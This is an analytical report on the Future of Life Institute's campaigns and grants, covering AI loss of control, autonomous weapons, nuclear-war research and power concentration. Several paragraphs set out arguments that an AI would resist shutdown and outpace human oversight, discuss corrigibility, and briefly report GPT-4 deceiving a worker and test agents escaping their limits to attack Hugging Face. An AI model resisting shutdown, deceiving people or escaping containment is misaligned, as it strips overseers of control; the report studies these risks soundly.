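No company scored above a C+ in either 2025 edition of the index, and Anthropic came first in both. In November 2026, Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" company on self-improvement. The two judgments can both be right, because the index measures a company's practices and not how fast it brings dangerous systems closer. A company may have better safety procedures than its competitors and still do the most to speed up the race.

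The panel has only seven members, so one or two severe markers can shift a grade. The experts also depend on what companies disclose, so a company that publishes a good policy may outscore one that takes equal care in private. FLI chooses the questions, and it campaigns against several of the companies being graded. Using outside judges reduces that conflict of interest but does not remove it. Most importantly, a high grade would be little evidence that anyone could control superintelligence, because nobody has built a system on which to test the relevant methods.

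### Why FLI thinks nobody can win the race

Aguirre's answer to that last question is that nobody could. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says people meaningfully control an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people could not control superintelligence in this way.

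The first is that an AI system and its operators would compete for control. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. Its operators would therefore have to restrain something faster and better at strategy than themselves, and it could study and eventually defeat any restraint they designed.

The second reason applies even if the system's goals match its operators' goals. Aguirre expects superintelligence to think far faster than people and to consider far more at once. If it worked 365 times as fast as its manager, it would do a year's thinking between one morning meeting and the next. She could approve its plans but not check them, so her approval would soon be little more than a formality.

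Aguirre's third reason is competition. A company or army that stops to check every decision will fall behind one that lets its system act alone. Companies and armies will therefore hand over more decisions than they would like, even if they know how to keep control. He had already argued in *Keep the Future Human* that races between companies and countries would make large-scale harm nearly inevitable, even while their systems stayed under control.

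From these he draws the conclusion in his title, that an ordinary tool gives its user power but an increasingly autonomous AI will "more and more absorb power" (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). If a government lets such a system run its supply lines, then its budget, then its diplomacy, each step makes the country stronger against its rivals but leaves officials with less knowledge and fewer staff to take the work back. In the end the system has the power, and the government has won the race but has nothing its rivals would want. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thought the paper touched on some of the hardest problems in AI safety.

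Research on corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, raises a serious objection to the first reason. Aran Nayebi (2026) restates five requirements for corrigibility, the first of which is that the system willingly shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button. Max Harms, a researcher whom Robert Wilbin interviewed, proposes training AI to defer to human control as its *only* aim. Previous researchers usually added this obedience to other goals, such as making the world better, and those goals gave the system reasons to resist. An AI with no other goal would have no reason to fight its operators, however clever it was, so control would not be a contest.

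Nobody has shown that this proposal would work for superintelligence. Harms thinks current training does the opposite, since it rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But if the proposal is even possible, it weakens Aguirre's claim that control is "essentially unattainable".

Corrigibility would not help the manager who has a year's work to check by tomorrow. She could stop the system, but she would not know when to. Here Aguirre's earlier essay supplies a better reply than the corrigibility researchers do, because it proposes chips that limit how fast a model can run. If engineers can slow a system down to a speed at which people can follow it, the gap in speed is a choice and not a law of nature. (A slow superintelligence might still have ideas that no human could understand, so this answers only part of the problem.)

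The remaining problem, competition, is political. Companies in a race will not slow their systems down voluntarily, so governments would have to make them. But governments would also have to enforce a prohibition, and if they are strong enough to ban superintelligence everywhere, they may be strong enough to require slow and obedient systems instead. A prohibition would be simpler to check, though. Aguirre makes a good case against racing towards superintelligence with present methods, but his case that no method could ever work is much weaker.

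*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* raises a more optimistic objection. It uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even an AI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. The argument is strongest when both sides are powerful, since each then has something to lose from a fight, and weaker if one side is vastly stronger. An AI that cooperates because doing so serves its own goals is also already outside human control, even if nobody gets hurt.

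FLI's campaigners do not consistently follow Aguirre's argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled. If he is right, honest scientists will never agree that anyone can build it controllably, and the prohibition proposed in 2025 would be permanent. But FLI wrote conditions for lifting the prohibition, and Brakel wants limits on AI self-improvement only until research has made it safe, and both positions imply that control is possible.

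### Present harms, enforcement and rivals

Critics immediately attacked the pause letter for distracting from the harm AI already does. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, whose paper is the first the letter cites, complained that FLI focused on imaginary future minds and neglected exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power. FLI replied in its FAQs that concerns about present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive", that discrimination, misinformation and job losses were "also deeply concerning", and that it had supported laws against them.

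Laws on testing and liability can address both kinds of harm, but public attention is more limited. A newspaper that puts a story about extinction on its front page has less room there for one about a biased hiring program. Still, the letter did mention propaganda and jobs, and FLI's later work on deepfakes and children suggests that it took the criticism seriously, or at least saw that such issues were popular.

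In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence at all. FLI said in 2023 that it might be wrong about how soon such systems would come, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. That is a reasonable argument for precaution, though it does not by itself establish how much precaution is justified.

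Amodei makes a related complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and so provoked a backlash. He does not name FLI in that passage, but FLI's letter was the best-known demand of the period. At the time, FLI could point to only a few incidents, such as GPT-4 tricking a worker into solving a test meant to keep out machines. By September 2026 Aguirre had stronger examples, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. He said companies had "already lost control of their products". The agents escaped their limits, but people could still shut them down, so these were failures of containment and not yet loss of control in the full sense.

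Enforcement was the weakest point of the original letter. FLI wanted a "public and verifiable" pause but did not say how anyone would verify it. Aguirre's later answer relies on the small number of companies that make advanced AI chips. Governments could require these companies to build in controls, such as making a chip stop working unless it keeps receiving a coded permission. Governments could also locate a chip by timing its replies to a signal. A chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than about 150 kilometres away, because even light can't make a longer round trip in that time. Other controls could record how much computing went into training a model, without revealing the model itself.

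These methods could work well against large data centres, but the chip controls do not stop programmers from using a new technique that needs a hundredth of the computing power. Aguirre concedes that computing power may one day become nearly irrelevant as a measure. The controls also give governments a great deal of power over computing, which he accepts as better than letting governments own the most powerful AI. Brakel's call for more investment in verification suggests that the technology is not ready for a treaty.

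The objection about rivals has become stronger as FLI has called for longer pauses. In 2023 FLI answered that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That answer was plausible then, but it doesn't work for a pause of 15 years. FLI now has to rely on its other argument, that nobody, including a rival who went ahead, would gain from building an uncontrollable system.

A government that believed *Control Inversion* would have reason not to build superintelligence. Aguirre thinks that China and the United States must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build it, after which a treaty could assure both that the other is not cheating. But a leader who sees even a small chance of controlling superintelligence may fear losing the race to build it more than they fear uncontrolled AI. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis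 for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects competing incentives to make even a voluntary slowdown unlikely. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. FLI therefore needs *Control Inversion* to convince the people who have most reason to doubt it.

### What the grants have paid for

FLI's description of its grants seems to conflict with its campaign for a prohibition. According to its *Grantmaking work*, the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support research on AI safety, which may take decades. FLI probably wrote this in its early years and has not updated it, but it still describes the grants on loss of control fairly well.

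| Programme | Awards | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants, 2015 | 37 | About $7 million | Completed |
| Grants on the safety of artificial general intelligence, 2018 | 10 | About $2 million | Completed |
| Technical PhD fellowships, since 2021 | Varies by year | Tuition and $40,000 a year | Closed; last deadline 21 November 2025 |
| Technical postdoctoral fellowships, since 2021 | Varies by year | $80,000 a year | Closed; last deadline 5 January 2026 |
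| US-China AI governance PhD fellowships, since 2024 | Varies by year | Tuition and $40,000 a year | Closed; last deadline 21 November 2025 |

Musk gave $10 million for the first programme. Almost 300 teams applied, and FLI chose 37 projects in July 2015. Its website now lists 34 of them. The average grant was about $190,000. Several teams studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, which matters because people find it hard to write down everything they value. A group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions. Other teams studied the economics of automation and how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy that the philosopher Nick Bostrom planned at Oxford and Cambridge.

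Hardly anyone else funded such work in 2015, so even small grants could persuade academics to enter the field. The grants went to universities and covered many subjects, and FLI did not yet require applicants to share its view of the worst danger.

The 2018 programme was smaller, and FLI limited it to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks. One of the ten grants supported Owain Evans at Oxford, who studied whether an AI could solve hard problems by splitting them into small steps that people can check. Another funded Allan Dafoe's research on how governments and companies could manage the arrival of such systems. Both questions are directly relevant to *Control Inversion*. If people can check a clever system's work one step at a time, Aguirre's second reason is somewhat weaker.

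On 3 June 2021, weeks after Buterin's gift, FLI announced a $25 million programme to reduce existential risks from AI and other dangers. This was almost three times what it had awarded in 2015 and 2018 together, but about a twentieth of the proceeds from the donated coins. FLI's list of programmes has no entry for the $25 million as a whole, so it does not show how much went to research on loss of control.

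The first part of that programme was fellowships, named after Buterin, for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers doing technical work to prevent an AI catastrophe. A student who receives $40,000 a year for five years costs FLI $200,000 before tuition, more than the average project grant of 2015. All fellows can also claim up to $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. FLI now lists the awards as "technical" fellowships, without Buterin's name.

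Fellowships are a slow way to reduce a danger that FLI considers urgent. A student who started in 2022 may finish in 2027, and Aguirre says AI as capable as the best human experts could arrive before then. Funding fellowships makes more sense if FLI's prohibition succeeds and gives researchers decades to work, or if the danger is further away than FLI says. The fellowships also train people who can advise governments or judge the companies' claims, which would be useful in either case.

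The US-China fellowships fit the campaign better, because any prohibition depends on both governments and few researchers understand both well enough to help design an agreement. FLI began the fellowships in 2024 for doctoral students who study how the two countries govern AI and how they could cooperate on it.

FLI also made five direct grants to organisations in 2022, 16 in 2023 and six in 2024. These grants cover far more than loss of control. In one of its more technical projects, FLI worked with the company Mithril Security on using secure hardware to govern AI. Aguirre would need this kind of tool to enforce his caps. Another project, the Quantitative AI Safety Initiative, aims for numerical safety guarantees like those engineers give for aircraft or bridges. Under FLI's position statement, nobody could build superintelligence without guarantees of this kind.

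FLI lists no open competition for technical AI safety projects since 2018. Its later research competitions covered other subjects, such as nuclear war and AI-driven power concentration. It has supported technical work mainly through fellowships and through grants to organisations it selected itself, and it does not accept unsolicited funding requests. All three fellowships are closed, so a researcher who wants to work on controlling AI currently has no FLI programme to apply to.

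## What has it said and funded on autonomous weapons and nuclear war?

FLI has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, eight years before it first called for a pause in AI. It was still campaigning in November 2026, when countries meeting in Geneva again failed to start negotiating a treaty. But it has given other organisations little money for this work. Its only known grant specifically on autonomous weapons was for $136,918 in 2015. It set aside at least $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war.

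### The 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge

In July 2015 FLI published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but the researchers wrote that autonomous weapons need no such rare materials. They therefore expected that if one major army built autonomous weapons, others would follow, and mass production would make the weapons as common as Kalashnikov rifles. The black market would then supply them to terrorists, dictators who want to control their own people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The researchers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

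This argument applies even if the weapons work as intended. A drone that reliably recognised its targets would be more useful to a dictator than an inaccurate one, because he could kill his opponents and spare everyone else. The fear is therefore closer to FLI's worry about power concentration than to its worry about loss of control. The researchers granted that sending machines into battle would save soldiers' lives on the side that owned them, but they thought it would also make wars easier to start.

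In 2018 FLI asked researchers to pledge not to help anyone develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,400 people signed the pledge, which FLI released at an AI conference in Stockholm (Fortune, 2018). They gave the lack of international rules as their reason. FLI (2018) said the signatories hoped to encourage governments to reach their own agreement, with a UN meeting on the subject due the next month.

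Researchers who made such a pledge had some leverage, because advanced weapons need skilled engineers. That spring, academics had announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its plans for a military AI laboratory, and the university's president had responded by ruling out weapons without meaningful human control. But nobody enforces the pledge, and arms companies can still hire engineers who did not sign it.

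### *Slaughterbots* and its critic

FLI turned the letter's argument into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, which it released in November 2017 as a UN expert group on autonomous weapons met for the first time. In the film, an executive on stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries just enough explosive to pierce a skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists.

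By April 2018 FLI counted about 60 million views of the first film. It released a second, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in 2021, and now counts more than 75 million views for the two combined. If both counts are right, the second film and later views of the first added only about 15 million.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attacked the first film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. His article, *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*, was less about the drone than about the world FLI had put around it. He thought the plot needed four things to be true:

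- Governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody would have an effective defence against them.
- Governments could not keep these military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists would be able to carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He found these assumptions questionable at best and in some cases fanciful.

Stuart Russell, who appears in the film, replied to Scharre in the same magazine a month later with Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Ariel Conn. They argued mainly that autonomous weapons would let a small group kill as many people as an army could, limited only by the number of weapons it could buy. A thousand ordinary armed drones need roughly a thousand pilots, but a thousand autonomous ones need only someone to launch them. This is a good answer to Scharre's last point, because software would do the coordinating that he thought terrorists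 could not. It does not answer his other three points, which depend on what governments build, guard and defend against.

### What recent wars have shown

Governments now mass-produce small attack drones. FLI's weapons experts had tracked roughly 200 autonomous weapon systems deployed in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, probably from May 2025. The 200 must be types of weapon, not individual machines, since FLI's data also showed that Russia had sent some 3,000 Veter drones to Ukraine, which can find and attack targets by themselves. As the researchers of 2015 predicted, such weapons are cheap enough to make in large numbers. Scharre was right about their purpose, because armies have mostly used small drones against soldiers, vehicles and buildings, not to exterminate crowds.

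Both sides were partly right about defence. The armies in Ukraine hang nets over roads and jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots. These measures save lives but let many drones through, and people could not live in a city covered by nets. Jamming also gives armies a reason to make drones more autonomous, since a drone that picks its own target does not need a signal.

Armed groups have drones as well. Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought ones in Iraq before FLI released its film. But people flew those drones, and nobody has documented a terrorist attack with a swarm that chose its own victims. So far, FLI has been much more accurate about who would get cheap drones than about what they would do with autonomous ones.

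It is also uncertain how often *any* force lets a machine decide whom to kill. Fortune's *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had not confirmed that anyone had used autonomous weapons in battle. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists say armies have used drones that strike independently, but only in a few places. Tegmark went much further in FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), declaring that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors", without naming a case.

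The disagreement comes partly from the difference between what a weapon can do and how its owner uses it. A Veter can attack by itself, but a soldier may still choose the target, and the wreckage will rarely show which happened. Tegmark may be right, but he presented as fact something the UN and the ICRC had been unable to confirm three months earlier.

### The treaty talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the last good chance to meet that deadline.

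Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured one or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary standards.

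*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account is unusually detailed. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around every operative part of the proposal. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone understood. At about two on Saturday morning the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three both had been removed, and the states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

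A mandate to negotiate a treaty would have settled that the result should be binding. Under the text that states adopted instead, government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting, and states will then decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Russia or the United States can veto a binding protocol at that point too. The conference's Swiss president called the adopted text a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

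FLI had been more hopeful in September, when Anna Hehir, its head of military AI governance, said that states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text", which made a treaty the "clear next step". But Russia and the United States had weakened that text, a report by the convention's expert group, before they accepted it, so their consent was poor evidence that they would accept a treaty.

After the conference, Tegmark called its result an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". He probably meant the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Countries have taken an issue outside the convention before, when a group of them banned anti-personnel landmines in separate talks in 1997. Most of the world later joined the ban.

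But the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind the armies best able to build such weapons, at least at first. It might still shame manufacturers, discourage exports and set a standard that non-members find awkward to ignore. FLI warned in 2015 that mass-produced weapons could reach terrorists. How much a treaty would reduce that danger depends heavily on whether it covers the countries that make the most weapons, and it probably would not.

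In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute complained that governments were stuck on whether to have a binding treaty at all, and called for more nuance. His advice would suit the US government better than FLI, since agreed practices on testing and human supervision could start without a treaty but would do little to stop a government that wanted to break them.

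### Has the campaign shrunk?

FLI has kept campaigning on autonomous weapons, but its audience has changed. Until 2021 it mainly addressed researchers and the public, through the letter, the pledge and the two films. Since then, most of its work with a known date has concerned diplomacy. FLI's February 2023 newsletter led with the Belén Communiqué, in which Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a treaty. Its April 2024 newsletter, *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*, also led with the treaty, in the month of the Freetown and Vienna conferences. In 2025 FLI's experts were giving journalists figures on weapons already in use.

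In 2026 FLI was still working on autonomous weapons, alongside governments. On 23 September, during the UN General Assembly, it co-sponsored a forum in New York with Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, the UN Human Rights Office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists Nigeria's defence minister and Austria's foreign minister among the speakers.

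Tegmark addressed the same subject in the United States when the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its AI. He praised Anthropic and OpenAI for refusing to supply AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, which FLI regards as a form of power concentration. He argued that today's AI is too unpredictable to be trusted with decisions to kill, and that fully autonomous weapons would endanger the United States itself by spreading and by escalating conflicts. This account comes from PulseAugur's *Future of Life Institute urges lawmakers to ban autonomous weapons*, an automated summary that quotes one sentence of his statement. In that sentence, he said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law.

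That went further than the 2018 pledge, which relied on this kind of voluntary restraint. A company can drop its policy when it changes owners, needs money or faces government pressure. Tegmark's praise does not contradict his later attack on Anthropic, which concerned a different decision.

The campaign has probably become a smaller share of FLI's work, even if it has not itself shrunk. FLI's total spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and none of the four recent projects that its website promoted in November 2026 was about weapons. FLI has also left some of the work to others. Stop Killer Robots, for instance, counts the states that favour a treaty, and the ICRC provides legal authority that a think tank lacks.

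### AI and nuclear war

FLI's film *Artificial Escalation* (2023) connects its work on military AI with its work on nuclear war. In the story, the United States and China have put AI into the systems that detect attacks, advise commanders and pass on launch orders. Each government relies on these systems because it fears that the other's are faster. An incident between the two countries then escalates faster than anyone can understand it, although neither government wants a war.

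A false alarm in a nuclear command system could kill millions of people, whereas a drone that kills the wrong person does terrible but limited harm. Keeping a person in charge of the launch would not be enough to prevent this, because an officer with four minutes to respond to a missile warning may approve whatever the software recommends. Aguirre raised the problem that people cannot check a superintelligent machine that works much faster than they do. The same problem arises in nuclear command even with AI that is not very capable.

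In 2024 FLI backed work on this danger through a $1.5 million award to the Federation of American Scientists, which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. The first payment appears to have been about $750,000. FLI's *2024 Grants* describes an 18-month project that brings together experts on security and technology to advise policymakers on four subjects, including nuclear deterrence and "autonomy and lethality". If the federation divided the money evenly among the four, the work on autonomy and lethality would receive $375,000, more than twice the size of FLI's only grant specifically about autonomous weapons.

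### The research on nuclear war

FLI's largest programme on nuclear weapons is for research into what a nuclear war would do to people and the planet, and is unrelated to AI. FLI invited applications in autumn 2022, when Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons. It offered at least $3 million in total and expected to give most projects between $100,000 and $500,000 over up to three years. Outside experts reviewed the applications in confidence and ranked them by impact per dollar. FLI's *Nuclear War Research* describes the ten chosen projects. FLI paid $619,861 for this kind of research in 2024.

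Most of the projects concern nuclear winter, the long global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. Fires in bombed cities would lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out and it could block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

The ten projects cover each step of this process:

| Step | Projects | What the researchers proposed |
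|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2 | List likely targets, and build software for designing and showing war scenarios |
| Fire and smoke | 2 | Simulate burning cities, and study what their smoke contains |
| Climate | 1 | Run a detailed climate model on three possible wars |
| Ozone and ultraviolet light | 2 | Estimate the loss of ozone and the damage to plants and plankton |
| Food | 3 | Improve forecasts of harvests, and study adaptation and trade |

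Alan Robock of Rutgers University received $500,000 for one of the food projects, according to FLI's *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security*. His team had estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion, mostly through hunger. Those estimates came from one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model. He proposed to use several climate and crop models, and to include fuel and fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination, crop changes and international trade.

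The biggest uncertainty is how much smoke reaches the stratosphere and how long it stays there, because every later estimate depends on both. The team studying smoke pointed out that earlier simulations had included only soot and released it all within about a day. In forest fires, other particles can weigh more than ten times as much as the soot. These particles could make the cooling worse or milder, because an organic coating may help soot absorb sunlight but also remove it from the air sooner. The climate project also includes a much smaller war, with as few as ten Hiroshima-sized bombs over eastern Europe.

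FLI was not neutral on nuclear winter. In August 2022 it had given its Future of Life Award to eight people, including Robock, for discovering the effect and publicizing it. In its September 2022 newsletter, FLI credited their work with influencing Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. But several of the projects test the older results with better models, and could show that those results were too pessimistic.

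Although FLI wants to prevent nuclear war, it asked for research on the consequences of such a war "rather than on mitigation". It presumably hoped to repeat what it thinks happened in the 1980s, when leaders became more willing to disarm after learning that even a successful first strike could starve their own people. Robock's team planned software that would let nuclear states calculate how many civilians their war plans would kill. Political scientists would need to study whether such figures change generals' minds. FLI invited research on military doctrine, but none of the ten projects is mainly about it.

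### The missing grants on autonomous weapons

FLI gave $136,918 to Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Denver, in its first round of AI safety grants, which Musk paid for. FLI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* describes a project to define meaningful human control of a weapon and publish a dataset of existing semi-autonomous weapons. Roff worked with Article 36, a British organisation that took her findings directly to diplomats. The project was cheap and well chosen, because governments at the UN were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. The ICRC still used the phrase in November 2026.

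FLI is not known to have made any grant specifically on autonomous weapons since Buterin's gift. The closest is a 2022 grant to Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters. FLI's *2022 Grants* lists the grant's subjects as nuclear weapons, irresponsible uses of AI "such as autonomous weapons", and positive visions of the future. FLI describes none of the 16 grants in its *2023 Grants* as being about autonomous weapons or nuclear war. In 2024 it supported The Elders, later its partner at the New York forum, but for a project on long-term leadership in general.

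One grant from 2025 could be an exception. FLI awarded $350,000 to the Peace Research and Education Program (FLI, *Peace Research and Education Program*, 2025) but published no description of the work, which may or may not have included research on military AI.

Other payments could be included in broader categories. FLI says it has funded film production on autonomous weapons at partner organisations, but it does not give the amounts. Its tax returns do not name foreign recipients, and many of the groups that lobby for a treaty are in Europe. A grant to one of them could therefore be missing from the public record, although FLI usually publicises work it is proud of.

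## What has it said and funded on AI-driven power concentration?

FLI fears that AI could give a government, a company or an AI system so much power that nobody could ever take it back. It counts its campaign for the EU's AI Act as work against this danger. In 2024 it also offered up to $4 million in grants for reducing the danger, which led to 13 awards. Most of the projects FLI describes investigate or measure concentrated power, and only a few would build something to counter it. FLI also supports licences and pauses for advanced AI, which could themselves concentrate power.

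### Three routes

FLI describes the danger most fully in its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. In the call, power can mean owning or being able to exploit a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials, controlling what people read and watch, or having firm control of government. Powerful groups in the past usually had some mixture of these, and FLI expects AI to concentrate most or all of them in fewer hands.

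A government could use AI surveillance to concentrate power. Secret police have always needed many people to read letters and follow suspects, and any of those people might leak, refuse or change sides. With AI, a government could watch a whole population with far fewer officers. It could also flood social media with convincing AI-generated posts until citizens no longer knew what to believe. FLI calls this "truth decay" and thinks democracy would not survive it.

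A company could concentrate power by selling something everyone needs. Suppose one firm's AI did most of a country's accounting, programming and customer service for less than any human would charge. Its competitors would close, workers would lose bargaining power, and ministries that relied on the same AI would hesitate to regulate the firm. FLI sees no satisfactory guarantee that such a company would share its earnings.

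Either way, most people would end up "economically irrelevant and politically impotent", and FLI believes there would then be "no going back". This is plausible because workers and soldiers have some power over rulers who need them, since they can strike or refuse to shoot, and AI could remove that need. But dictatorships and monopolies have also fallen to foreign rivals, better products and infighting among their leaders. FLI does not explain why AI would prevent all of these.

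In the last route, an uncontrolled superintelligence takes power and no human is in charge. This is the same threat as loss of control. Voters might still remove a president, and a court might still break up a company, but neither could restrain an AI system that ignored them. Research on keeping AI controllable therefore also reduces the risk of power concentration as FLI defines it, and a tally of FLI's grants by threat could easily count the same fellowship twice.

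FLI's remedy for corporate power is hard to reconcile with its account of loss of control. In its position statement, FLI favours "many-participant competitive markets", but Aguirre blames competition for pushing companies to hand decisions to machines they cannot supervise. Adding competitors would reduce monopoly power but would probably also speed up the race. The two views are compatible only if governments stop everyone from building superintelligence and companies then compete over weaker AI, so FLI's plan for preventing monopolies depends on its moratorium.

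### The AI Act and the Windfall Trust

FLI's best-known work on AI-driven power concentration is its lobbying on the AI Act. FLI describes a "successful push" to include foundation models (also called general-purpose models) in the Act despite fierce lobbying by large technology companies. It then pressed for the Act's adoption.

The law's scope mattered because a law that covered only particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, would have put most of the burden on the businesses that use it. A small recruitment agency would have had to answer for faults that only the developer of the underlying model could find or fix. Covering the model itself puts duties on the few companies that build such models and gives public authorities some power over those companies.

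The Act does not make those companies smaller, and a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a small one. It is mainly a safety law, and FLI also lists it among its work on extreme risk. FLI's part in the outcome is hard to judge, because the claim that it successfully pushed back against industry is its own, and the EU's governments and Parliament wrote the law.

FLI spent more on its own European staff and advisers than on grants for this campaign. Kindora lists a $120,000 grant to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, for "advocacy around the EU AI Act". FLI probably paid it in 2021, since Kindora groups it with the $10 million grant that almost certainly dates from that year. In 2024 FLI spent about $1.6 million on policy work in Europe, according to its tax return on Siviq, and another $36,665 on what it classed as lobbying there. Both 2024 figures cover all of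 FLI's subjects, not just the AI Act.

FLI describes its Windfall Trust as a project to develop fair ways of distributing the "vast amounts of capital" that advanced AI may earn. If one company came to earn a tenth of the world's income, taxing it would mainly help the country where it was based. A trust could also pay people in countries that had no power to tax the company. By the end of 2025 the Windfall Trust was a separate nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. FLI's tax return for 2024 lists no grant to it.

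Such a trust could relieve the poverty that concentrated wealth causes without making power less concentrated. People who live on a share of one company's profits depend on that company, with little protection unless they have a legal right to the payments and a say in how the trust works. The trustees of a fund that large would also be very powerful.

FLI has put far more money into news than into either project. It lists its support for the Improve the News Foundation, a related organisation, under power concentration because reliable information is a defence against governments and companies that try to control what people believe. Its grants to the foundation total $8.3 million, more than twice the ceiling of the 2024 call. FLI also lists Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and two groups that look for ways to give the public a say in AI, the Collective Intelligence Project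 and the AI Objectives Institute. The Collective Intelligence Project was one of five causes that shared a $2.47 million payment in 2024. The others included The Elders and research on nuclear war, and FLI's return does not show how much each received.

### The 2024 call for proposals

In May 2024 FLI expected to spend up to $5 million on a grant programme about power concentration. When it announced the programme that summer, in *New $4 million grants program!*, the maximum was $4 million. It began reviewing the first applications on 30 July. It planned a second round for 15 September, then moved it to 31 October.

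FLI invited academics, charities and civil society groups from any country to propose projects of up to three years. Applicants could ask for money to build a tool, do research, coordinate other groups, run an existing organisation or start a new one. FLI expected most awards to be between $100,000 and $500,000, so $4 million would have paid for between eight and 40 projects. It used outside reviewers, as in its nuclear war programme.

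FLI's suggested topics included "public AI", which a government or other public body, rather than a company, would develop and be accountable for. Another was AI assistants that are loyal to their users and would, for example, look for the cheapest loan even if a different bank had paid the developer for advertising. FLI also wanted ideas for sharing income if human labour loses its value, for finding out what the public wants by means other than elections, and for helping people take AI companies to court. It suggested studying why earlier attempts to restrain harmful industries, such as fossil fuels, had failed.

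FLI also named five kinds of proposal that were unlikely to succeed:

- Proposals that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities, the need for safety, or technical facts such as how easily users can remove a model's safeguards.
- Proposals that only did more of what governments and campaigners already do against monopolies and other concentrations of power.
- Proposals that treated "democratization" as simply making AI widely available.
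- Proposals that would probably transfer power to AI systems, even decentralised ones.
- Proposals in which AI was neither a cause of the problem nor part of the solution.

The third item excluded the popular view that the best protection against powerful AI companies is to give everyone the same AI. FLI objects that access is not the same as power. Even if a million people can use a chatbot, its owner still decides what it will answer, what it costs and when to withdraw it. This is a good objection to free access to a company's product, but it is weaker against models that people can download and run themselves, since no owner can take those away.

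Under these conditions, FLI chose applicants who broadly shared its view of the problem, as funders with a mission normally do. If their research supports FLI's view of open models, it will be weaker evidence than the same finding from researchers who started out neutral.

### What the projects do

FLI describes nine of the 13 projects:

| Kind | Recipient or project | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
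| Journalism | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military |
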